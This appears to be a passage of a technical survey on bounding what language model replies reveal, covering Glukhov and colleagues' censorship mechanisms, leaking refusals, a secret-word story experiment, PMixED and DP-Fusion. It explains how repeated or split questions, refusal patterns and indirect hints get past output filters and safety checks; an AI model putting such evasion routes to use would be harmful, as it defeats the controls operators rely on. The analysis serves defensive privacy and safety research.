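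Kasiviswanathan and Smith (2008) proved the general result in *On the 'Semantics' of Differential Privacy*. They represent what a reader knows as a probability for every possible database, with no restriction on those probabilities, and compare what the reader concludes after seeing the output with and without one person's record in the data. Under ε-differential privacy, the probability the reader gives to any statement differs between the two cases by at most e^ε − 1. At ε = 0.1 this is about 10.5 percentage points, whatever the reader knew beforehand and whatever the output was.

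A strong objection to the premise is that the operator doesn't need to know who holds the other half of a secret if they do the privacy accounting as though every reader holds it.

This caution has little downside in a database. *Interpreting Differential Privacy in Terms of Disclosure Risk* (2025) uses a "strong adversary", who knows everybody's record except the target's. This simplifies the analysis, because such an adversary has nothing general left to learn from the output, so any change in their beliefs must come from the target's record. The curator can hide that record by adding a little noise to a count, which stays useful to everyone else.

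With hazards, the operator worries most about the reader who is missing only the last piece, and that piece can be an ordinary fact. Suppose this reader has narrowed the opening of the town hall to 1842 or 1843. To keep the privacy loss of the reply to ln 3, the model would have to name the wrong year one time in four for everyone, including a pupil writing an essay on the town hall. Any fact that somebody doesn't already know could be the missing piece for some imaginable reader, so a cap on every reader's total gain would limit how much the model could tell anyone about anything. Dwork and Naor proved the same point about databases.

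### Noise and repetition

A published count of 412 is still useful if it is off by 10. The sentence "the safe is upstairs" is either right or wrong, so noise can only make it wrong some of the time. Suppose a model answers a yes-or-no question correctly with probability 0.6. An honest user who asks once gets a wrong answer four times in ten. The majority of 25 independent replies is right about 85 per cent of the time, and the majority of 100 is right about 97 per cent of the time. This noise therefore misleads users who rely on one reply but does little to stop someone who asks repeatedly.

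However, a privacy ledger would have accounted for the repetition correctly. Each reply is at most 0.6/0.4 = 1.5 times as likely under one true answer as under the other, so it adds ln 1.5, or about 0.405, to the privacy loss. With a budget of 1, the operator allows two replies, for a total loss of 0.81, and refuses the third. The second reply doesn't improve the reader's best guess, which is still right 60 per cent of the time overall. If the two replies agree, the reader is more confident, but if they disagree, the reader can only guess at random.

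A hundred replies would use 40.5 of the privacy budget, which is the loss in the worst case, where all the replies agree. In a typical run, 60 replies give one answer and 40 give the other, so 40 on each side cancel and the remaining 20 move the odds by a factor of 1.5^20, or about 3,300. Counting the worst case for each reply gives a total much higher than the typical loss, but it stops the questioner 98 replies earlier. The operator doesn't need to recognise that the hundred questions are the same, because every reply counts against the budget.

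Limiting leakage can also harm ordinary users by denying them answers. Glukhov and colleagues propose a mechanism that sometimes withholds an answer instead of giving a false one. It returns the model's reply with probability t, and otherwise returns an empty string. The operator sets t to the permitted leakage divided by the largest expected leakage that any question could cause. (Their ε caps expected leakage, not privacy loss.) Suppose a reader gives each of four options a 25 per cent chance of being correct, and the model's reply would settle the question. The reply would leak ln 4, or about 1.39 nats (units of information based on natural logarithms), which equals 2 bits. If no question could leak more and the cap is 0.1 nats, t is about 0.07, so the model answers about 7 times in 100.

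They prove that the mechanism reduces the model's usefulness to honest users by the same proportion on every question where the operator applies it. They also prove that, under any mechanism that meets their cap, an honest user can learn at most the cap, plus an allowance for how far the user's question differs from the protected one, plus an allowance for what the reply teaches about permissible conclusions. A locksmith whose honest question nearly coincides with the protected one can therefore learn little more than the cap allows, however the operator designs the mechanism.

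### Stories that never contain the word

Many practical safeguards check the text of a reply for forbidden content. Experiments with harmless secrets can test whether this limits what a reply conveys. In *Can You Keep a Secret?*, Holtzman and West (2026) gave a language model a secret word, told it not to mention, reference or hint at the word, and asked it to write a short story of five to eight paragraphs. They used 15 words, including "violin", "patience" and "invoice". A second model, by default another copy of the same model, then read two stories with different secrets and had to say which one went with a given word. Guessing would be right 50 per cent of the time. Each pair of stories appeared in both orders and with each word as the target, which makes 420 trials per model and cancels any preference for the first story.

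The secret word never appeared in any story, but Anthropic's Sonnet 4.6, whose secret was "violin", described a stringed instrument of warm amber wood and a character who finds its bow. Anthropic's Opus 4.6, whose secret was "lighthouse", wrote about an old man who climbs a spiral staircase to polish a great lens.

| Writer and reader | Correct when told not to reveal the word | Correct when told to avoid anything associated with it | Exact word named within 20 guesses |
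|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick (Meta) | 79.3% | 26.7% | 8 of 30 |
| Opus 4.6 (Anthropic) | 78.1% | 25.0% | 14 of 30 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 (DeepSeek) | 77.6% | 47.5% | 13 of 30 |
| Sonnet 4.6 (Anthropic) | 70.5% | 26.0% | 8 of 30 |
| Grok 4 (xAI) | 63.9% | 30.3% | 1 of 30 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (Google) | 44.6% | 21.0% | 0 of 30 |
| GPT-5.4 (OpenAI) | 41.9% | 8.8% | 1 of 30 |

The last column comes from a harder test, in which the reader sees one story and must name the word without any options. A result well below 50 per cent in the other two columns is also a leak, because a reader who knows about the pattern can reverse every guess. When told to avoid everything associated with the secret, most models wrote stories conspicuously far from it. Opus 4.6, with the secret "patience", wrote about a man who smashes a plate and drives off at over ninety. Avoiding these associations did make the exact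 word much harder to name, and readers managed it in only 2 of 210 trials, down from 45.

Some conditions produced no detectable leak. With short jokes, the readers scored between 46 and 55 per cent. Opus 4.6 told the same joke about atoms for 11 of the 15 words, and a reply that doesn't change with the secret can't reveal it. With five-paragraph essays, only Llama 4 was clearly above chance, at 71 per cent. With stories, the 3- and 8-billion-parameter Llama models showed no detectable leak, while the 70-billion-parameter model reached 84 per cent.

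The experiment also differs from hazard leakage. The secrets are single words in the model's instructions, not knowledge from its training. Holtzman and West chose the words themselves, and with random common nouns the rates for the four models that leaked most fell to between 60 and 70 per cent. All the readers were models, and the researchers leave a formal test with human readers for later.

The operator could instead have a capable model check the meaning of each reply before it goes out. This would catch the violin, but the result depends on which model does the reading. DeepSeek V3.2 matched its own stories 78 per cent of the time, while Opus 4.6 matched those same stories 87 per cent of the time. If a checker finds nothing in a reply, a better reader may still find something.

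A cap on privacy loss would not have this weakness. Suppose that any story is at most e^ε times as likely with one secret word as with another. Because the reader sees two stories, the evidence can favour one match over the other by at most a factor of e^(2ε), so no reader, however capable, can be right more often than e^(2ε)/(1 + e^(2ε)). At ε = 0.1 this is 55 per cent. Conversely, Llama 4's 79.3 per cent means that ε for its stories is at least about 0.67. For GPT-5.4, reversing the guesses gives at least 0.16 when it was told not to reveal the word and at least 1.17 when it was told to avoid everything associated with it, so the stricter instruction made its stories easier to tell apart. These figures are rough because they rest on about 15 stories per model and instruction. They are also only lower limits, and no experiment with particular readers can establish the upper limit that a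 privacy budget needs.

### What is left of the argument

Free text can have a worst-case bound. A cap on privacy loss doesn't depend on a reply's length, its wording or any distance between texts, and it accounts correctly for repetition. If a model tells the same joke about atoms whatever the secret is, its cap is zero for every reader.

The premises about length and wording hold, but they only rule out caps that rely on length or on checking the text. The premise about noise holds as a claim about how noise harms honest users. The premise about the reader matters most, because it also limits what a better hazard score could achieve. Even a perfect score couldn't give the date of the town hall a single value, since the date is useless to one reader and gives another the whole code. If an operator scores the date for the better-informed reader, ordinary facts have to be blurred or withheld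 for everybody, but scoring it for the typical reader leaves no cap for the one who knows the other half. The argument therefore rules out a bound on the reader's total gain that is both useful and independent of the reader.

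## Leakage as a change in the questioner's belief

In a 2024 preprint, Glukhov and colleagues made the most direct attempt to bound the hazard of a single answer. They measure how much the model's replies change the questioner's beliefs, and define a class of safeguards that keep this change below a chosen limit. They modeled this on differential privacy, which they hope will change thinking about AI safety as it once changed thinking about privacy.

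### Scoring one reply

Suppose an operator wants to keep people from learning that B is the right answer to a four-option question. A questioner gives B the probability p before consulting the model and p′ afterwards. Glukhov and colleagues define the impermissible information leakage as

p′ · ln(p′/p).

The logarithm measures how many times more likely the questioner now thinks B is, and the factor p′ multiplies this by the questioner's new probability for B. The factor is justified by comparing two questioners, one whose probability rises from 0.1 to 0.9 and another whose probability rises from 0.001 to 0.009. Both probabilities grow ninefold, so the logarithm alone gives each questioner a score of 2.20 nats, even though the first now practically knows the answer and the second still has no idea. With the factor, their scores are 1.98 and 0.02 nats.

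The same effect occurs with a six-digit code. A reply that gives only the last digit raises a stranger's chance of guessing the code from one in a million to one in a hundred thousand, a leakage of about 0.00002 nats. For someone who already knows the other five digits, the same reply raises the chance from one in ten to certainty, a leakage of 2.3 nats.

| Belief in the protected answer before | After | ln(p′/p) | Leakage in nats |
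|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 2.20 | 1.98 |
| 0.001 | 0.009 | 2.20 | 0.02 |
| 0.25 | 1 | 1.39 | 1.39 |
| 0.9 | 1 | 0.11 | 0.11 |
| one in a million | 1 | 13.8 | 13.8 |
| 0.25 | 0.05 | −1.61 | −0.08 |

The score is negative when a reply makes the questioner doubt the protected answer.

For a given p, one answer can leak at most ln(1/p) to the questioner, which is the score when the questioner ends up certain. This maximum is 1.39 nats for a four-option question, 13.8 for a six-digit code and 27.6 for a twelve-digit code, and it grows without limit as p approaches zero. Unlike the sensitivity of a count, it depends on how little the questioner knew at the start. For a six-digit code, the operator can reasonably assume that nobody starts below one in a million. A set of instructions has no list of alternatives to count, so the smallest sensible p is hard to determine.

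The score also doesn't measure harm. A stranger who learns the whole code receives 13.8 nats and someone who was missing one digit receives 2.3, but both can now open the safe.

With free text, a difference in wording alone can count as leakage. Glukhov and colleagues allow the forbidden answers to be a set of strings, such as every text that contains a working version of some program, and add up the scores of all the strings in the set. Suppose a questioner already knows the code but thinks the model is equally likely to write it as "482913" or "48-29-13". The reply then leaks 0.69 nats, although the questioner has learned nothing about the safe. To avoid this, the operator has to treat all strings with the same meaning as one answer. That requires a reliable test of whether two strings mean the same thing, and Frias's audit showed how badly a common kind of test can fail.

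### A cap on the average reply

A model may reply differently each time, so Glukhov and colleagues average the leakage over every possible series of replies, weighting each series by its probability. They call this average the expected impermissible information leakage.

Mutual information, the standard measure of how much one quantity reveals about another, adds up the changes in belief over all possible answers. Glukhov and colleagues' measure differs in covering only the forbidden ones. Suppose a questioner gives each of the four options a 25 per cent chance, and a reply then convinces them that C is right when the protected answer is B. The reply counts as 1.39 nats of mutual information but as zero in the new measure, because only belief in B matters and that has fallen to zero. Glukhov and colleagues think this is correct, since a questioner who is sure of a permissible answer is no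 danger. But it means that a model can meet the cap by lying convincingly, and honest users would receive the lie too.

For a given protected question, a safeguard is a (k, ε)-information censorship mechanism if the expected leakage is at most ε for every questioner in a chosen set and every list of k questions. The definition takes the worst case over questioners and questions but averages over replies, so a rare reply may still reveal everything.

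The operator has to limit the set of questioners, because no finite ε would hold for every conceivable questioner unless the model's replies didn't depend on the secret at all. Suppose a model states the secret one time in a hundred and otherwise sends nothing. If the questioner gave the secret probability p before asking, the average leak is 0.01 · ln(1/p). This is 0.14 nats for a six-digit code, and it exceeds any limit if p is small enough.

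### Adding up several replies

The operator would like to know the leakage of k replies from the cap on each one. A questioner can open a new conversation for every question, so the mechanism can't rely on remembering what it has already said, and there are far too many combinations of questions to check one by one. The composition theorem, Glukhov and colleagues' rule for adding up leakage, therefore starts from a cap of ε on each reply:

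total expected leakage ≤ kε + a dependence term.

The dependence term measures how much the replies reveal about one another to someone who already knows the secret. If the secret completely determines each reply, the term is zero and the caps add. Glukhov and colleagues suggest that this could hold when every reply follows from a single true answer.

The sum of the individual caps doesn't bound the leak for the split secret, where the coin flip A and the masked bit B together show whether the safe is upstairs. The caps add up to zero, and the dependence term accounts for the entire leak. The theorem is correct if both positions count as forbidden, but the operator can't calculate the dependence term from the individual caps. They would need to know how the particular replies that this questioner collected depend on each other, which is the check on combinations that the theorem was meant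 to replace.

The operator could instead add someone who already has A to the set of questioners. That person also starts at 50 per cent, so the operator has to specify how they would interpret a reply, as well as what they believe about the safe. For them, B on its own leaks 0.69 nats and the dependence term is zero. The ledger now records the leak before it happens, but the cap on B also applies to people who have never heard of A. To bring B down to ε = 0.1 by withholding it at random, the model could send it only about 14 times in 100.

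The theorem also has a gap: the last step of its proof sums over all possible answers, so it only works if all of them count as forbidden. If only "upstairs" is forbidden and the questioner gives it a probability of 0.1, the two halves still leak nothing separately and the dependence term is 0.07 nats, but together they leak 0.23 nats on average, more than three times the supposed limit.

A second difficulty is that the definition and the proof use different averages. The definition weights each reply by how often the model sends it, and the proof weights it by how likely the questioner thinks it is beforehand. Suppose a truthful model tells anyone who asks that the code is 482913, and that this is the only forbidden answer. The model always sends that reply, so the average over actual replies is 13.8 nats. A stranger gives that reply a one-in-a-million chance beforehand, so the average over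 expected replies is only 13.8 millionths of a nat, although the code has leaked completely.

Measuring leakage on real replies gives a sensible figure for a single reply, but the caps on each reply no longer add up to a cap on the total. Suppose the secret is a number with twenty binary digits, so it has about a million possible values, and the model reveals only one digit per question. One digit doubles a stranger's belief in the true number from about one in a million to two in a million. That is a leakage of 0.0000013 nats, or 0.000026 nats when added up over twenty questions. The dependence term is zero because the secret determines every digit. But all twenty digits together reveal the whole number, which is a leakage of 13.9 nats.

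Both difficulties disappear if the operator counts every possible answer as forbidden and averages over the replies the questioner expects. The measure then becomes ordinary mutual information. Each binary digit leaks 0.69 nats, twenty leak 13.9, and the theorem holds. But the measure no longer distinguishes forbidden answers from permissible ones, which was its purpose. This matters little for a code, because no possible code is permissible to reveal.

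Even then, the theorem covers only questions chosen in advance. For example, a thousand drawers might each hold a random six-digit number, one of which is the code. A model will tell people which drawer has the code and what number is in any drawer they name. Two questions fixed beforehand, "Which drawer?" and "What is in drawer 7?", leak about 0.014 nats on average, because drawer 7 is the right one only one time in a thousand. Someone who waits for the first reply before naming a drawer gets the full 13.8 nats. Composition in differential privacy also covers questions that depend on earlier answers.

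### Withholding replies at random

The mechanism that sends the model's reply with probability t, and otherwise an empty string, would meet the definition. Glukhov and colleagues adapted it from a 1994 survey method by Mangat, and the operator sets

t = ε / (largest expected leakage from any one question),

or 1 if the largest leakage is already below ε. The proof is short. An empty string leaks nothing, and a real reply arrives only a fraction t of the time, so the average leakage is t times what it would have been. Since that was at most the largest leakage, the product is at most ε.

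The largest expected leakage plays the role that sensitivity plays in a database. But it is a maximum over every possible question and every questioner in the set, and the preprint gives no way to calculate it for a real model.

One substitute for the true maximum leakage is the largest leakage the operator finds by testing the model on many questions. If the tests miss the worst question, its leakage exceeds ε by the same factor as the true maximum exceeds the measured one. Suppose the largest leakage found is 0.5 nats, but an untested question would reveal the whole answer to a four-option question, which is 1.39 nats. With ε = 0.1, the operator sets t to 0.1/0.5 = 0.2, and the untested question leaks 0.2 × 1.39 = 0.28 nats, nearly three times the permitted amount.

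The other substitute is to assume the worst and use ln(1/p) for the most ignorant questioner in the set. This is safe and needs no testing, but the model answers less often. With ε = 0.1, it gives 7 answers in 100 when the secret is one of four options, but only 7 in 1,000 when it is a six-digit code. This substitute can't be used either if nobody can say how small p might be, as with instructions.

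Allowing for repeated questions lowers these numbers further. At 7 answers in 100, someone who asks the same question ten times in separate conversations has a 53 per cent chance of getting at least one reply, and the expected leakage is 0.73 nats. This is within the composition theorem's limit of 1 nat for ten questions. After 14 questions the limit exceeds 1.39 nats, the whole secret, so it no longer excludes anything. To hold ten questions to a total of 0.1 nats, the operator would have to cap each at 0.01, and the model would answer about 7 times in 1,000. Glukhov and colleagues acknowledge that the probability of a reply can become quite low.

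### Refusals that leak

The proof assumes that an empty string tells the questioner nothing. This is true for the mechanism as defined, because the decision to send a reply is a random draw whose odds don't depend on the question or the secret. If the model itself sometimes declines to answer, those refusals have to count as ordinary replies, with their own leakage. But because the draw doesn't depend on the question, it also withholds 93 out of 100 bread recipes. An operator would much rather withhold only the replies that bear on the secret, but then a refusal can reveal something about it.

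Database researchers ran into this problem with query auditing. An auditor checks each query against the earlier answers and responds truthfully unless the answer would expose somebody, in which case it refuses. Suppose three colleagues received bonuses that total 300 euros, and an analyst who knows the total asks for the largest. If the largest was 120 euros, the auditor can answer, because this doesn't determine any one person's bonus. If it was 100 euros, all three must have received 100, so the auditor refuses. But it refuses only in this case, so the refusal reveals all three bonuses.

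*Denials leak information* (Kenthapadi, Mishra and Nissim, 2013) deals with the general problem. A method that can tell whether past answers have exposed anyone is not safe for deciding whether to answer the next query, because its refusals may leak information. Refusing some harmless queries at random as cover does not remove the leak, as Xiong points out in the lecture slides *Statistical Databases Query Auditing*. The auditor would also have to remember which queries it refused at random and recognise the same query in different words. If the auditor always refuses when the bonuses are equal and half the time when they aren't, each refusal still doubles the odds that they are equal.

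Kenthapadi and colleagues propose simulatable auditing, in which the auditor decides whether to answer a new query without looking at its answer. The decision depends only on that query and the earlier queries and answers. The analyst has all of these too, so they could have predicted the decision and learn nothing new from it. *Query Auditing*, a University of Texas lecture, describes such auditors as provably free of leaks about the actual data. However, these auditors refuse more queries. In the bonus example, the auditor must refuse to name the largest bonus whatever it is, because as far as the analyst knows it could be 100. In *Statistical Database Auditing Without Query Denial Threat* (2014), the auditor instead works out what each refusal reveals and allows for it in later decisions.

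A language model's refusal can also leak information. If a questioner considers four options equally likely, and the model withholds only the reply that would confirm the right one while talking freely about the other three, its refusal leaks 1.39 nats (ln 4), as much as the reply would have. Under a simulatable policy, the decision to refuse depends only on the question, so the model would refuse to discuss any of the four.

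With text, though, it is harder to make refusals predictable. Suppose the operator knows that the owner made the code from the year the town hall opened, and has the model refuse questions about the town hall. The rule depends only on the question, but someone who doesn't know where the code came from couldn't have predicted the refusal, and can learn from it where to look. An auditor protecting a table has no list of sensitive topics to reveal, because every row has the same protection. The operator can make the refusals less revealing by refusing questions about every public building in the town, but then people interested in local history lose those answers too.

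The refusal must also be a fixed text. If the model composes its own refusal, or writes something harmless instead, the wording can vary with the secret. Holtzman and West found this in stories they collected from models that were hiding a word. When they gave the model a different concept to focus on, the leak shifted only partly to that concept.

### What an honest user can still learn

To limit what an honest user can learn under any mechanism that meets their cap, Glukhov and colleagues measure the usefulness of a reply by its mutual information with the answer to the user's own question. For every protected question and every questioner in the set, the user's expected gain is at most the sum of

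- the cap ε,
- the uncertainty that would remain about the user's question if one already knew the protected answer, and
- what the reply teaches the questioner about permissible answers.

The combination with the smallest sum sets the limit.

If every possible code counts as forbidden, the third part is zero. The second part is zero for the locksmith who wants the code, and for anyone else whose question the code would answer, so they can gain at most ε. Someone who only wants to know whether the first digit is odd or even is asking for 0.69 nats. With ε = 0.1 they can get at most 0.1 nats, about as much information as a reply that is right 72 per cent of the time. A baker asking about bread loses nothing under this theorem, because the code contains no information about bread. A user who wants both the code and an unrelated alarm number can learn all of the alarm number but at most ε about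 the code.

This matters for dual-use knowledge, which has both harmful and harmless applications. Someone who knows how to carry out a dangerous procedure generally knows many of the ordinary facts it rests on. To the extent that the protected answer contains those facts, the theorem limits what the model can teach about them to a student who has no interest in the procedure. A better mechanism cannot avoid this, because the limit follows from the cap.

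The operator can give honest users more information by protecting less. If only the last digit of the code is protected, the model can reveal the other five, which carry 11.5 nats of information, but then anyone can open the safe in at most ten attempts. The cap limits only what the reader learns about the protected question, so narrowing that question shifts the difficulty to choosing the right one.

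The "remaining uncertainty" connects one person's question with another's, so the theorem's proof assumes a single set of beliefs that covers both people. To a pupil who has never heard of the safe, the code and the year the town hall opened are unrelated, but to a questioner who knows how the owner made the code, one determines the other. The cap therefore applies to the pupil's question about the town hall if the shared beliefs are the questioner's, but not if they are the pupil's. The preprint doesn't discuss whose beliefs to use.

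### After the preprint

Glukhov and colleagues posted the preprint in July 2024, revised it that October, and presented the work at the International Conference on Learning Representations in April 2025. The conference version keeps the definition of the cap, the composition theorem and the limit on usefulness, but moves the random withholding of replies to an appendix. It also tests more models on more questions. In those tests, replies from models with safety training and filters, including one that had been through unlearning, still raised a questioner's belief in the correct answers to hazardous multiple-choice questions.

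Unlearning is further training intended to remove particular knowledge from a model. The conference version names it as a promising way to build an information censorship mechanism, provided that researchers concentrate on methods with guarantees. The cap would then come from the model's lack of knowledge, and the operator would not need to withhold replies at random. A model that really lacked the knowledge could not leak it directly, but it could still supply the town hall's year to someone who has the rest, and so leak a protected answer that it did not contain.

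Later work on a different kind of secret supports a similar view of filters. *Inadvertent Context Leakage in Language Models* (2026) examines secrets in a model's context, the text it has in front of it while answering. It reports that when a model correctly refuses to reveal such a secret, its other, harmless outputs still carry information about the secret's value. It suggests that protecting these secrets may require information-theoretic guarantees on how the model generates its text.

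## Bounds for text when the secret sits in a private document

Free text can have a proven bound on what it reveals if the secret is in a document the model reads while answering. The operator can run the same model without the document and keep the answer close to what that run would produce. This is the strongest counterexample to the claim that only numbers can have a privacy budget, and several research groups have built versions of this method.

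### Two distributions for every token

A language model samples each token from a probability distribution over its vocabulary. This sampling already supplies the randomness that differential privacy needs, so the operator doesn't have to add noise to the words.

Suppose a private letter says that the safe is upstairs, and someone asks a model that has the letter in its prompt where the safe is. For each token of the reply, the operator

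1. runs the model with the letter, which gives a private distribution over possible next tokens,
2. runs it without the letter, which gives a public distribution,
3. mixes the two, giving the private distribution the largest weight λ that keeps the mixture within a set divergence of the public one, and
4. draws the next token from the mixture, adds it to both prompts and starts again.

Suppose the model would answer "upstairs" 98 per cent of the time with the letter and 50 per cent of the time without it. If the privacy loss per token is capped at 0.1, the largest permitted λ is about 0.1, and the model says "upstairs" 54.8 per cent of the time. Where the letter makes no difference, as with the "The" that opens the sentence, λ is 1 and the cap does not change the reply.

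This cap can serve as a privacy budget because the operator sets it before the model writes anything, it holds for every reader, and the caps on successive tokens add up as they do for counts.

However, a reply has many tokens, and at 0.1 each, a total of 1 covers only ten tokens. To fit 900 tokens into the same total, the operator would have to cap each at about 0.0011, and the model would then say "upstairs" 50.06 per cent of the time.

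Researchers therefore usually cap a kind of average of the ratio between the two distributions, instead of the ratio for every single token. This is the Rényi divergence of order α:

D_α(P‖Q) = 1/(α − 1) · ln Σ Q(x)·(P(x)/Q(x))^α,

where the sum runs over all tokens x. At high orders the largest ratio dominates the result, and as α approaches 1 it becomes the average logarithm of the ratio. These divergences also add up over tokens. At the end, the operator converts the total into an ordinary ε with a small failure probability δ by adding ln(1/δ)/(α − 1). At order 2, a cap of 0.01 on each token lets the model say "upstairs" about 55 per cent of the time, and a cap of 0.1 about 65 per cent.

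### A private collection of texts

*Differentially Private Next-Token Prediction of Large Language Models* (Flemings, Razaviyayn and Annavaram, 2024) applies the method to protect a collection of texts used to fine-tune a model (train it further). Its protocol, PMixED, divides the collection into 80 parts and fine-tunes a separate copy of GPT-2 on each. For every token, it selects each copy with a probability of 0.03, mixes the distribution of each selected copy with that of the original GPT-2, averages the mixtures and draws from the average. About 9 per cent of the time, it selects no copy and draws the token from the original model's distribution. Each part influences only one copy, and the averaging dilutes that influence further.

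The reported results for PMixED use a total privacy budget of ε = 8 and δ = 10⁻⁵ for 1,024 tokens. The measure of quality is perplexity, which is lower the better a model predicts real text. A perplexity of 25 means that the model is as uncertain as if it had to choose between 25 equally likely tokens. On a set of Wikipedia articles, the original model scored 38.63, a model fine-tuned without privacy protection 25.11, and PMixED 31.95. The protocol therefore kept about half the benefit of fine-tuning. Its perplexity was also lower than that of a model trained privately with noise, by 1 point on the Wikipedia articles and 3 on a second set of texts.

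The 1,024 tokens are about 750 words, and all users of the model share that limit. Once they have used it up, only the original model can keep answering. Flemings and colleagues call this perhaps the biggest limitation of their method. They could extend the same ε to 8,192 tokens, with perplexity 1.6 points worse, but a service with many users would use those up in minutes. A model trained with differential privacy has no such limit, because its answers are post-processing.

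Every token also uses the same share of the budget, whether or not the private texts affected it. An earlier method, SUBMIX, deducted the divergence that actually occurred, so its deductions depended on the private data. It could also run out of budget before answering all the queries.

The guarantee also assumes that the secret wasn't in the original model's training data. PMixED limits only what the private collection adds, so if GPT-2 had been trained on the same text from the web, the privacy accounting would not include any leak from that training. Flemings and colleagues point out that researchers have extracted personal information from GPT-2.

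### A private document in the prompt

*DP-Fusion* (Thareja, Nakov and colleagues, 2025) applies the same idea to a document in the model's prompt. Someone first marks the sensitive tokens and sorts them into groups such as names, dates and case numbers. For each token of its reply, the model runs once with all groups blacked out, which gives a public distribution over the next token, and once per group with only the other groups blacked out, which gives a private one. DP-Fusion mixes each private distribution with the public one, averages the mixtures and draws a token from the result.

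They tested this on 100 cases from the European Court of Human Rights. Qwen 2.5, a model with 7 billion parameters, paraphrased each case in at most 900 tokens. An attacker then saw the paraphrase and the document with the secret group removed, and picked the secret from five candidates, so guessing would succeed 20 per cent of the time. The attacker column below gives the results of the attack that did best on the unprotected paraphrases.

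| Method | Perplexity | Attacker picks the right secret |
|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase of the full document | 1.03 | 63% |
| Paraphrase of the blacked-out document | 1.46 | 28% |
| DP-Fusion, cap of 0.01 per token | 1.459 | 26% |
| DP-Fusion, cap of 0.1 per token | 1.426 | 29% |
| DP-Prompt, wide range | 4.26 | 57% |
| DP-Decoding, strongest setting | 14.15 | 16% |

DP-Prompt clips the model's scores for the next token to a fixed range, and DP-Decoding mixes the model's distribution with a uniform distribution over the vocabulary. Both damage the text much more than mixing with the public distribution, because a uniform distribution doesn't favor grammatical text. DP-Prompt's "wide range" paraphrases were readable, but their ε was above 100,000. When Thareja and colleagues narrowed the range to a tenth of that, the output was gibberish, and the formula still gives an ε of about 5,100 for 900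 tokens at the highest temperature they tried.

DP-Fusion writes fluent text but loses most of the benefit of having the full document. Perplexity is 0.43 lower with everything shown than with everything blacked out, and DP-Fusion at the looser of the two caps achieves about 0.03 of that reduction. When another model judged which paraphrase kept more information, it chose DP-Fusion at that cap over the blacked-out version 56 per cent of the time.

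The guarantee is also weak. Across the settings, ε ranged from 16 to 66. Since e^16 is about 8.9 million, even at the lowest ε a six-digit code that the model would otherwise guess one time in a million could appear in every paraphrase without violating the bound. The attacker did no better than with the blacked-out document, but that result covers only the attacks tested and doesn't follow from the proof.

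The method kept more of the benefit on a set of medical reports in which more than half the text was private. With a cap of 10 per token, DP-Fusion's paraphrases scored 0.830 for similarity to the originals, compared with 0.840 for unprotected paraphrases and 0.497 for the blacked-out version, while the attackers' average success rate fell from 69 to 17 per cent. But a cap of 10 per token adds up to thousands over a reply of several hundred tokens, so the only evidence of protection is the experiment.

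The bound covers only marked tokens. The best of three automatic taggers that Thareja and colleagues tried missed 3.9 per cent of names and did worse on codes. When they used it to mark the documents, the attackers succeeded 38 to 43 per cent of the time against DP-Fusion and 51 per cent of the time against simple redaction. They also assume that no group reveals anything about another, although a case number may well reveal the year.

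### What one document added to one reply

These worst-case caps give little information about how much a particular reply revealed. Flemings, Jiang and colleagues (2024) measure this in *Estimating Privacy Leakage of Augmented Contextual Knowledge in Language Models* with a quantity they call context influence. For each token the model wrote, they take the absolute difference between its log-probabilities with and without some part of the document, then add up these differences over the reply.

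Context influence separates what the model learned from the document from what it already knew. If a model gives John Doe's address when the prompt contains it, and gives the same address when the prompt is blacked out, the address came from its training and its context influence is close to zero. In one example, a model summarised a news story in which a Japanese politician asks the defence minister about aliens. When the model wrote "UFO", the word in the story with the most influence was "UFO", followed closely by words like "Japan", while "flying" and "object" had little influence. Influence is generally greatest when the document contains something the model's training wouldn't have led it to expect.

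An operator can't use this number as a cap, because it is calculated for one document and one reply, after the model has written the reply. The number also depends on the document, so showing it to the reader may leak information about the document. Calculating it requires the model's full distribution, which providers of closed models don't publish. The operator can use it to see which parts of a document a reply relied on, but not to predict how much the next reply will reveal.

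### A sensitivity that was too small

The guarantee is only as good as its proof, and the text itself gives no sign of a mistake. *ADePT* (2021) describes a system that rewrites sentences to hide who wrote them. An encoder turns a sentence into a list of n numbers, z, the system clips the list and adds noise, and a decoder turns the result back into a sentence. The clipping and noise are

z′ = z · min(1, C/‖z‖) + noise,

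where ‖z‖ is the length of the list in the ordinary geometric sense (the square root of the sum of the squares) and C is the cap on it. This looks like the clipped wage bill, and *ADePT* claims a proof that the system is differentially private.

After clipping, every list lies within a sphere of radius C, so any two are at most 2C apart, and *ADePT* used 2C as the sensitivity. But Laplace noise has to be scaled to the sum of the absolute differences between the lists, not the straight-line distance. Suppose two lists have n = 100 entries each, all C/10 in one and all −C/10 in the other. Both lie on the sphere, 2C apart in a straight line, but each pair of entries differs by C/5, so the differences sum to 20C. The noise is therefore ten times too small, and a reported ε of 1 can be a privacy loss of 10. In general, the noise is too small by a factor of √n.

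*When differential privacy meets NLP* (Habernal, 2021) proved that ADePT isn't differentially private. The true sensitivity is at least six times higher than the one ADePT used, even for a very small encoder, and the share of sentences without protection could easily reach 100 per cent. *How reparametrization trick broke differentially-private text representation learning* (2022) confirmed this by experiment, with a privacy loss that grew out of control as n increased, and found that a second system, DPText, had an infinite privacy loss for every n. According to *DP-BART for Privatized Text Rewriting under Local Differential Privacy* (2023), ADePT was also first trained on the same datasets it later rewrote, with clipping but without noise, so the decoder may have learned some of the sentences it was supposed to hide.

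Such mistakes are common enough that *DPrivBench* (2026), a test of how well language models reason about differential privacy, includes flawed claims in which the noise doesn't match the true sensitivity.

PMixED's proof also has a doubtful step. It compares the average with and without one copy of the model by way of the original model, using the claim that two mixtures each within a cap of the original's distribution are within four times that cap of each other. This is not true of Rényi divergence at a single order. Suppose the original model gives some token a probability of one in a million, one mixture gives it one in ten thousand, and another gives it one in ten billion. At order 2, both mixtures are within 0.01 of the original, but the divergence from the first to the second is 4.6, not 0.04. The step would be valid if the cap also held at orders up to twice as high, but PMixED enforces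 it at only one order. Averaging over many copies makes the error smaller but doesn't restore the stated ε.

DP-Fusion takes its total from the same proof, but its printed formula has 4β where PMixED's has 4αβ. At order α = 2, PMixED's term is twice as large. With only one group of sensitive tokens, the comparison is directly with the public distribution, so the doubtful step isn't needed.

### A ledger for each answer

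*Answer-Only Disclosure* (Yuan, Du and colleagues, 2026) compares directly with a public process and explicitly tracks the divergence. In its setting, a user has a private document on a laptop and a small model that can read it, while a much larger model runs on a company's servers, the cloud. The user may see everything, but the cloud should learn as little as possible about the document. The user decides what to show the cloud, which may be no more than the question itself.

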